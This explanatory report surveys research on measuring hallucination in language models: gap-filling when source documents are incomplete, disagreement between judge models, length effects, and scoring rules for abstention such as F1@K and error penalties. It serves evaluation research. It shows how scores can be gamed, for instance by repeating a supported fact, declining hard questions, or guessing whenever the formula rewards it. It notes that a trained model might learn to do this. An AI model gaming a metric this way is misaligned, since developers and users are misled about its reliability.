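In the largest study of strengthening, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients"; changing a finding from past to present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by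 expert writers.

Asking for accuracy did not reduce the number of broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and many readers would accept a change of tense, in particular, as ordinary summarising.

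### A pilot with partly covered questions

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), independent researcher Vahid Mohammadi judged each part of an answer separately, using five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies them for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough.

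He paired each question with six versions of the reference material. Three versions each covered one part, one covered the first and second parts, one covered the first and third, and one covered everything. This produced 30 cases with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. He designed the incomplete versions to invite a wrong conclusion. For example, one version explains that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main visa holder. It omits what the surcharge pays for, so a model may wrongly conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

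A judge model gave each part one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Did not answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim anyway |
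| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

An answer counts as "answer plus claim" if it states something more strongly than the source does or adds a fact the source doesn't contain, even a true one. Advice doesn't count unless it states a fact. "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" contains an unsupported claim, because the hedge doesn't cancel what follows it. When the source doesn't cover part of a question, skipping that part is as acceptable as saying "I don't know", so the score doesn't show whether the model told the user about the gap. A student who asks about her 70% average and gets no reply on it would want to know why.

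Mohammadi tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each answered every case five times, which gave 150 responses and 450 judged parts per run. In the default run, the model received only the material and a sentence telling it that it was an advisory assistant. In the other run, he added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as the judge. Apart from the refusals, the percentages below leave out refused parts:

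| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |
| Refusals | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions removed nearly all the gap-filling. The high default rates therefore reflect what these models do when nobody tells them how to use the material, and are not evidence that the models can't restrict themselves to it. A reported rate of unsupported claims is incomplete without the exact instructions, which can change it by more than 70 points.

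Commercial products that answer from a customer's documents differ just as widely. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested several of them with questions whose answers were not in the documents. The systems answered between 0% and 98% of these questions anyway, depending on each system's policy for such cases.

In Mohammadi's test, most of the errors that remained after the instruction were claims that the model made stronger than the source did. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered a question about using one with a plain "No". The material listed the requirement as "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", but the model answered that explicit consent was necessary. Questions that seem to call for a yes or a no may encourage this, because a short answer has little room for "many" or "such as".

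He sampled each case repeatedly because a single response proved unreliable, even at the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. In an earlier trial at that setting, one case received the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

### Changing the judge

Mohammadi also labelled three samples of 30 parts himself without seeing the judge's verdicts. He reports his agreement with the judge as a share and as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

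In the first round, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts (kappa 0.89). Both disagreements were over correct answers with something added, so he created the "answer plus claim" verdict. In the second round, they agreed on only 18 parts (kappa 0.45). He attributed five of the 12 disagreements to his own mistakes and three to additions the judge had missed, and considered four borderline. He then wrote rules for advice, paraphrase and strengthened wording. In the third round, on responses from the instructed runs, they agreed on 20 parts (kappa 0.52).

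Both judges could easily tell whether a model had answered, but they had much more trouble deciding whether an answer went slightly beyond the source material. Agreement was high in the first round partly because the early verdicts did not cover whether answers went beyond the source.

He then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge all the same responses again:

| | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
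|---|---|---|
| **Covered parts with an added claim** | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 8% | 19% |
| **All parts handled correctly** | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 44% | 32% |

With Haiku as judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama in the default runs (95% interval: 1 to 19 points). With Sonnet as judge, it was 2 points behind Llama, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead, so Sonnet's judgments don't show which model is better. The two models also differed in the kind of error they made. Sonnet judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 85% of the gaps, compared with 93% for Llama, but added to 56% of the covered parts, compared with 41% for Llama.

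Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, since switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised Haiku's measured rate of additions by 31 points and Llama's by 15. But Haiku and Llama write differently, and Haiku could be bad at noticing the kind of addition it tends to make. Sonnet's figures aren't necessarily right either. In the third round of labelling, Sonnet agreed with Mohammadi on 22 of the 30 parts, only two more than Haiku did.

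The drop in gap-filling is far too large to be explained by the sample or the judge, but the other results are provisional. One person wrote the 30 cases, the rules and all the hand labels. Both judges come from Anthropic, which also made one of the two models. The instructed version of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored so close to 100% under the first judge that the cases may be too easy to distinguish between stronger models. Mohammadi acknowledges these limitations and recommends reporting results from more than one judge.

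### Scores that penalise an honest gap

RAGAS, a ready-made toolkit for testing systems that answer from documents, calculates a "faithfulness" score, which is the share of a response's claims that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi applied it to 20 responses that he had labelled by hand, treating any score below 1 as a sign of at least one unsupported claim. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 of the 20, and his own judge matched them on 19.

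Even the figure of 15 overstates RAGAS's ability to detect unsupported claims. Every response scored below 1, including the five that he considered clean, so RAGAS was right only where a response did contain an unsupported claim. A program that flagged every response would have done equally well. No other cut-off separated the clean responses from the rest.

The toolkit had counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The library example shows what this can do to a score. Suppose the chatbot states the four facts from the leaflet and then deals with the e-books in one of three ways:

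| What it writes about e-books | Supported statements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about e-books." | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| "Children can borrow five e-books." | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The response that admits the information is missing scores no better than the one that invents it, and the response that ignores the parent's question scores best. A developer who used this score to choose between chatbots would favour one that doesn't mention gaps in its text. This makes the score unsuitable for tests in which the text is deliberately incomplete, though Mohammadi does not call it a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its text.

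One remedy is to label admissions of ignorance separately, leave them out of the precision calculation, and count them as abstentions. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for human annotators, which separate information that the article does not mention from "supplementary" text, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

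### Whether longer answers contain more errors

A longer answer has room for more additions, but a larger share of its claims won't necessarily be wrong. Early evidence linked long answers to uncertainty. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words and told them to be as concise as possible. They called any response of more than three tokens verbose. They measured quality by recall, defined as the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. This measure should favour longer responses, but recall was on average 12 points lower for verbose responses than for concise ones.

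There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did 9 points better on questions about books and films when it was verbose. Models tended to be less certain when they wrote more, and some of the extra words came from listing several possible answers. A hard question could make a model both wordy and wrong, so these results do not prove that length causes errors. An answer counted as verbose if it had just four tokens or more, so the results may not apply to answers of several paragraphs.

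Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) later varied length directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked the claims against Wikipedia and then Google. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

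The number of errors grows more than the four-point drop suggests. If the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one, because it has five times as many claims and nearly twice the error rate.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several. They found little evidence that one error leads to the next. When they put a false statement in the first sentence of a biography and had GPT-4o continue, 91.2% of the later claims were correct, compared with 90.8% when they left that sentence unchanged.

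Newer models can write more without a higher error rate. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, except in the programming questions. A judge then searches for the cited work and checks whether it exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

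On the legal questions, Fan and colleagues varied how much two models reasoned before answering. The last column below multiplies the number of claims by the error rate:

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Error rate | Wrong claims, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
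| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

Both models made more claims at the higher setting. GPT-5.2's error rate fell sharply overall, although it was higher at medium effort (33.5%) than at low (28.8%). Opus 4.5's error rate hardly changed, so as it made more claims, it also made about 100 more wrong ones. The researchers checked at most five claims per response, or 1,500 in all, and the claim counts at the high settings were close to that limit. The full answers may therefore have grown by more than the table shows.

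The same test shows how often models cite a real source for claims that the source does not support. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. Under the paper's criteria, answers must not change over time. On questions about research, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search gave a faulty reference for 6.4% of its claims, but the cited work did not support 51.6% of them. At least 45% of its claims therefore paired a genuine reference with unsupported content. Opus 4.5 with web search gave faulty references at a similar rate, 7.0%, but had fewer unsupported claims, 29.5%.

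These rates are high partly because a claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and because many papers were available only as PDF files, which the models could not open from a link. In a check of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of verdicts about content. Developers have since replaced both models.

A model can also write too much without getting anything wrong. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. They include factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages too vague to answer, such as "help". For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. The score is:

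excess length = characters in the model's reply − characters in the shortest sufficient reply

Negative results count as zero. A model's overall score is the average of its median excesses on the three types of prompt. Of 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored lowest, at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

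YapBench counts extra characters without checking whether the text is true or even makes a claim. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, several models answered "Jupiter" and correctly added its diameter and mass. YapBench would have penalized a greeting of the same length equally. To measure how much information a model volunteers, an evaluator can instead count the claims in its answer and subtract the number of facts in the reference answer, which gives the *claim surplus*. Neither number measures how many of the extra claims are unsupported, so both should accompany precision, not replace it.

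### When an addition is a fault

The facts about Jupiter suggest an objection to this way of grading, which is that it seems perverse to mark a model down for an addition that is true and useful. A strict rule can also make answers worse. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), a study of medical and general questions, models that had to rely strictly on retrieved documents did worse than models with no documents in 30% of cases. Models that could use the documents more flexibly scored better.

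Readers can't tell which sentences in an answer came from the source. If a chatbot gives a parent four points from a leaflet and one from memory, all in the same confident tone, the parent has no reason to doubt the one from memory. Citations do not solve this. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* examines wrong answers that two commercial systems gave to questions the documents did cover. One system cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers, and the other had retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello add that an exact percentage or a name makes an unsupported claim sound more authoritative, and that few people will search through a long video to check it.

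The case for penalising unsupported additions is stronger when an organisation offers the chatbot as a guide to its own rules and people act on the answers, as with immigration, university admissions, benefits and medicine leaflets. A fee or deadline from the model's memory may be out of date or apply to someone else, and a user who relies on it can lose money or a university place. An evaluator of such a service should count every unsupported addition as a fault, even one that turns out to be true, because the model could not have known that it was currently true of that organisation.

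The objection is stronger when the user wants to learn about a subject and no single text is the authority on it. Someone who asks a general chatbot about Jupiter may enjoy extra facts, and an engineer who asks for ideas expects the model to go beyond the notes she pasted in. In these cases, the evaluator should check whether additions are true and relevant, not whether one document supports them.

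Strengthening a source's claim is harder to excuse in either setting. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad statement can make science easier to follow if the evidence supports it, but they consider any broadening of a text's conclusions a fault when the user has asked only what the text contains. An applicant who reads that "the score needed is 6.5" learns nothing beyond the guidance, and without its word "most" she may not think to check her own programme.

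A chatbot can sometimes satisfy both sides by marking what it adds: "The leaflet doesn't mention documents, but many libraries ask for proof of a child's age." Under Mohammadi's rules, this would still be an unsupported claim, which is sensible for the library's own chatbot. For a general assistant, the marking at least lets the parent know to ask the library before she sets out, so the evaluator could put marked additions in a separate category and check them against the web.

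## Turning claims and abstentions into a score

A judge model's verdicts on thousands of claims are too many to read, so the evaluator has to condense them into a few numbers. Developers compare models by these scores, so a formula that rewards guessing may lead them to prefer a model that guesses. A useful way to compare formulas is to work out what behavior would earn a model the highest score under each one.

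### Measuring a single answer

The chatbot's answer about library cards contains six claims, and the leaflet supports four of them. The reference answer contains four facts, and K stands for that number. Majithia and colleagues calculate four measures from counts like these:

| Measure | Formula | Library answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |
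| Recall | supported claims ÷ K, but never more than 1 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| F1@K | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.80 |
| Claim surplus (ΔK) | all claims in the answer − K | 6 − 4 = +2 |

F1@K combines precision and recall using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, the ordinary average is about 0.63, but the harmonic mean is 0.40. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

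Evaluators without reference answers have to set K another way. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the models' responses on a given type of task, so K depends on which models are tested. If the typical response to the parent contained ten claims, K would be 10 and the chatbot's F1@K would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. Even an answer that gave only the four facts would score 0.57.

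The surplus also depends on how finely the splitting tool divides the text. Majithia and colleagues found that their tool usually produced two or three more items than human annotators did. They argue that this bias cancels out because the tool splits reference answers the same way it splits responses. That is roughly true of precision and recall, which are ratios, but not of the surplus. If the tool split everything in the library example twice as finely, eight of 12 claims would be supported and the reference answer would contain eight facts. F1@K would still be 0.80, but the surplus would double to +4.

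### High scores for poor answers

Scoring on precision alone would make a very short answer the safest. A chatbot that told the parent only "A card is free for residents" would have a precision of 100%, compared with 67% for the original answer, but the parent would not learn that a guardian has to sign. F1@K corrects for this by including recall. The short answer's recall is only 0.25, which lowers its score to 0.40.

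But the recall formula counts supported claims, not the facts they cover, so a model can raise its recall by repeating the same fact. Suppose the chatbot writes: "A card is free for residents. Residents pay nothing for a card. There is no charge for residents. If you live here, your card costs £0." The leaflet supports all four claims, so precision, recall and F1@K are all 1 and the surplus is zero, even though the answer omits three of the four facts.

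F1@K does not penalise redundancy, so a model can inflate its score by repeating one correct fact, although Majithia and colleagues say the metric prevents this. The flaw may not have affected many of their scores, since the people who checked the pipeline rarely found claims that overlapped or meant the same thing. It would be more serious if a developer trained a model to maximise the score, because the model could learn to repeat itself.

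Repeating supported claims can also raise the score without removing any errors. If the chatbot added four restatements of the leaflet's facts to its original six claims, eight of its ten claims would be supported, and F1@K would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. The answer would still include the two unsupported claims, that the parent needs a birth certificate and that her daughter can borrow five e-books. The padding would show only in the surplus, which would rise from +2 to +6.

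To fix this, the judge can decide whether the response conveys each fact in the reference answer, and recall becomes the share of facts conveyed. The repetitive answer about free cards would then have a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, the same as the single-sentence answer. This requires a second round of judging, which adds cost and introduces errors of its own. The evaluator should also remove duplicate claims before calculating precision, because restatements would otherwise still make errors a smaller share of the claims.

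### When a doubtful claim raises the score

F1@K also rewards some guesses. The rule below is a derivation from the formula, not a finding about how models behave. Call the number of supported claims S and the number of all claims N. As long as S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (N + K)

Now suppose that S is below K and the model is considering one more claim, which has a chance *p* of being supported. The claim adds 1 to N for certain and *p* to S on average, so the expected score becomes:

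2(S + *p*) ÷ (N + 1 + K)

This is higher than the current score if *p* is greater than S ÷ (N + K), which is exactly half the current F1@K.

For example, suppose the leaflet also gave a limit for e-books and a loan period, so that the reference answer contained six facts. A chatbot answering from memory states the original four correctly and says that it doesn't know the other two. Its F1@K is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.80, so any guess with a better than 40% chance of being right would raise its score on average. If it guesses the e-book limit with a 41% chance of being right, its expected score rises slightly, to 0.802, even though what it tells the parent is more likely to be wrong than right.

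F1@K encourages guesses in an incomplete answer but discourages doubtful additions once the answer contains K supported claims. At that point recall can't rise any further, so the score depends only on precision, and a new claim has to be roughly as reliable as the existing ones to avoid lowering the expected score. In the original library answer, where four of six claims are supported, a seventh claim would need a 69% chance of being supported, slightly more than the current precision of 67%.

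Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a closely related result for programs that decide whether to apply a label to an item, such as a topic label to a medical article. If the program's probabilities are calibrated, it maximises F1 by applying the label wherever the probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. F1 can't exceed 1, so this cut-off can't exceed 50%. If claims replace labels and the cap on recall has no effect, their F1 becomes 2S ÷ (N + K). Their theorem gives the best cut-off for a whole batch of decisions, while the derivation above concerns adding one claim to an existing answer.

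Lipton and colleagues also point out that the cut-off depends on the rest of the batch, so an item with a given probability may get the label in one batch and not in another. Similarly, a guess that lowers the score of a good answer can raise that of a poor one. An answer with an F1@K of 0.20 gains from a claim with an 11% chance of support, so the formula encourages guessing most when the model's answer is poorest. In the extreme case, a program that can't tell its items apart gets its best F1 by applying the label to every one. They consider this undesirable, and it would be equally so in a chatbot.

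### Penalising wrong answers

For a question with a single short answer, the evaluator can control guessing more directly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

*p* − L(1 − *p*)

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only above that threshold:

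| Error penalty (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading, any guess that might be right is worth making. F1@K is also lenient, because until a response has K supported claims, a guess needs at most an even chance of being right to be worth adding. Up to that point, F1@K discourages guessing no more than a penalty of 1 would.

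The rule is not new. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Researchers write it in several ways, which can make equivalent scores look different. Kalai and colleagues give credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) builds the threshold into all the scores. For a threshold of 75%, the versions are:

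| Version | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Threshold built into the scores | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

All three scales rank models identically and make the same guesses worthwhile. But a score of 0.70 is good in the first row and bad in the second, where a program that always abstains gets 0.75. Anyone publishing a score therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

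### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

An error penalty can reverse a ranking even if it is very small. In the 2025 announcement of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues published rounded SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. These differ somewhat from the results of their later rerun, but they show the same pattern. The lower rows of the table follow from the first three:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
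|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not answered | 1% | 52% |
| Correct among questions answered | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Average score, L = 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Average score, L = 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |
| Average score, L = 9 | −6.51 | −2.12 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini leads by two points. The models tie when 24 − 75L equals 22 − 26L, which gives a penalty L of 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04. At any higher penalty, GPT-5-mini is ahead. On these figures, an evaluator would prefer o4-mini only if they believed that a wrong answer does less than a twenty-fourth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. In the later rerun it is 0.08, which is still small.

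GPT-5-mini does not score well either. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is higher than GPT-5-mini's score at any penalty above 0.85. Comparing a model with this program is a simple way to check whether the model's willingness to answer does more good than harm at the chosen penalty.

The F-score in the table comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempts right can reach the same score by answering only 19% of all questions correctly.

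This F-score improves on accuracy, but it has the same form as F1@K, with the total number of questions in place of K, and so it has the same weakness. A guess raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. With an F-score of 30%, GPT-5-mini would gain from guesses that had a 16% chance of being right. The SimpleQA paper describes a single-number score without this loophole, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model must be right in at least 90% of its attempts to avoid a negative score, and none of the models in that 2024 paper were.

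### Telling the model the rule

If the prompt doesn't mention a penalty for wrong answers, a model may guess only because it was given no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, as students do in exams. The researchers also want developers to add such rules to the best-known benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests attract less attention.

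They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the plain condition, the models received only the questions. In the others, the prompt set the credit for abstaining at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also combined each condition with their consistency check, which makes a model abstain if its two answers to a question disagree.

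Kalai and colleagues report these average scores at a penalty of 1:

| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the consistency check helped more than stating the rule did, even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. This suggests that part of the difficulty is recognising a doubtful answer, which stating the penalty does not solve. The check requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and the researchers did not adjust for this extra computation.

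When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties, so a developer would no longer lose points by adopting it. At a penalty of zero, abstaining would have gained nothing, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by only one or two points.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but still not nearly enough.

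### Whether models follow the threshold

The wording of a prompt may cause a model to abstain more often, so a rise in abstention does not prove that the model is estimating its chance of being right. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

With a stated threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. A higher threshold should increase abstention, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

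Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. A model that follows the rule may answer a question at a threshold of 50% and decline it at 90%, but it should never do the reverse. The worst checkpoint was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

These models might have failed because they could not estimate their chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Even a model that responded only gradually to the threshold could score about 0.22. So these checkpoints did not apply the rule even when they only had to compare two percentages.

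The checkpoints are much smaller than leading chatbots. Moon notes that, unlike Kalai and colleagues' four models, they did not adjust to a higher threshold on a related set of questions. He also summarises earlier studies which found that large models follow a stated threshold only partly. In one, GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%. In another, leading models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

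Low scores alone don't show which step went wrong. When Moon's checkpoints had to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right, so at a threshold of 75% they had few answers worth giving. To check whether a model follows the rule, an evaluator should ask the same questions at several thresholds and look for any that the model declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring rule "provides an incentive" but does not ensure that the model estimates its chances accurately.

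### Who sets the penalty

The evaluator chooses L, and that choice can decide the ranking. When the four models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues received only the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, at 37%. At a penalty of 1, it came second, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4. The two rankings reflect different views of how bad a wrong answer is, so neither is more correct.

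L is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong answer, which people outside the field can discuss in practical terms. A librarian might accept one wrong answer about e-book limits for every correct one, since a child who tries to borrow too many will just be unable to download the extras. The librarian might want nine correct answers for every wrong instruction about documents, because each mistake sends a family home. An immigration adviser would presumably set L much higher.

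Kalai and colleagues accept that the seriousness of an error depends on the situation. In their example, misstating a lift's capacity is worse than making up what an acronym stands for. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers to these outcomes. A common choice is a net score like the one Artificial Analysis publishes, which sets L at 1. The resulting 50% threshold is arguably better than none, but it suits few decisions about medicines or visas.

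The evaluator should therefore agree on the penalty with the people who run the service before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose one that favours a particular model. Publishing the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions takes almost no extra work and lets readers recalculate the score for a different L.

It is less clear whether the prompt should state the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot users rarely specify how confident an answer should be, so a test that doesn't state the penalty is closer to ordinary use. If a library writes its own chatbot instructions, the best test uses exactly those instructions, whether or not they mention a threshold.

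### Penalties in longer answers

The error penalty requires each response to be graded as correct, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues used only these three outcomes for simplicity, and they would like future tests to deal with phrases such as "I would guess". The chatbot's answer to the parent doesn't fit any of the three, because it contains both four useful facts and two unsupported claims.

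One way to extend the penalty is to award a point for each reference fact that the answer conveys and deduct L for each unsupported claim. Admitting a gap and repeating a fact both earn nothing. This is a suggestion that follows from the two approaches above, and the studies described here have not tested it. The table compares it with F1@K for several answers to the parent:

| Answer | F1@K | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 3 |
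|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts, birth certificate and e-book limit | 0.80 | 2 | −2 |
| Four facts and "I have no information about e-books" | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| One fact stated four ways | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| One fact stated once | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| "Please ask the library" | 0 or left out | 0 | 0 |

The F1@K of 1.00 in the second row holds if the evaluator counts the admission as an abstention and not as an unsupported claim.

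Under the points rule, guessing at a missing fact raises the expected score only if the guess's chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L), regardless of the rest of the answer. A claim about anything outside the reference answer can lose points but never gain any. This scoring suits an assistant that explains an organisation's rules better than a general assistant, whose users may welcome additional information.

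The points rule can seem harsh. At a penalty of 3, the chatbot's original answer scores worse than "Please ask the library", even though it told the parent how to get a card. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the claims. If the splitting tool turned the e-book sentence into three claims, the penalty for the same mistake would triple. The rule also penalizes the invented birth certificate no more than the invented e-book limit, unless someone assigns a separate penalty to each kind of error.

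### Leaving abstentions out of the average

Many evaluators exclude questions the model declined to answer from the average. Majithia and colleagues do this with F1@K to report abstention separately from answer quality. It made little difference in their test because models almost never declined, but it can badly distort the comparison when models decline more often.

Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, and that every model gets an F1@K of 0.90 on the easy ones and 0.30 on the hard ones if it answers. One model answers everything, another declines the 20 hard questions, and a third answers only ten of the easy ones. The average depends on how the evaluator treats an abstention:

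| Treatment of an abstention | Answers all 100 | Declines the 20 hard ones | Answers 10 easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Counted as 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Counted as 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

If the evaluator leaves abstentions out of the score, the model that declines 90 questions ties with the one that declines only the hard ones. A developer could then raise a model's score by making it decline hard questions. The share of attempted SimpleQA questions that a model gets right has the same weakness, since a model could reach 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest.

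Counting abstentions as 0 creates the opposite problem. The model that answers everything ranks first, because even a mostly unsupported answer with a score of 0.30 scores higher than "I don't know". A credit of 0.5 gives the most sensible ranking in this example. As with the credit for abstaining in a short-answer test, a model then does better to abstain whenever its answer has an expected score below 0.5. Someone has to choose this credit and justify it, as with the error penalty.

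The detector's mistakes and the definition of abstention also affect the average, whichever treatment the evaluator chooses. Majithia and colleagues treat correcting a mistaken assumption as abstaining, so a response that correctly told a parent she had misunderstood the rules would not count towards the model's average.

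## A worked case: eleven models on questions about UK government services

CitizenQuery-UK, the test built from gov.uk, uses most of the methods described so far: an abstention detector, a program that splits answers into claims, a judge model, F1@K and the claim surplus. Majithia and colleagues at the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, NASA and several universities published it in February 2026. They describe the test in enough detail for readers to check its conclusions against its numbers, which support some conclusions better than others.

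### How the test works

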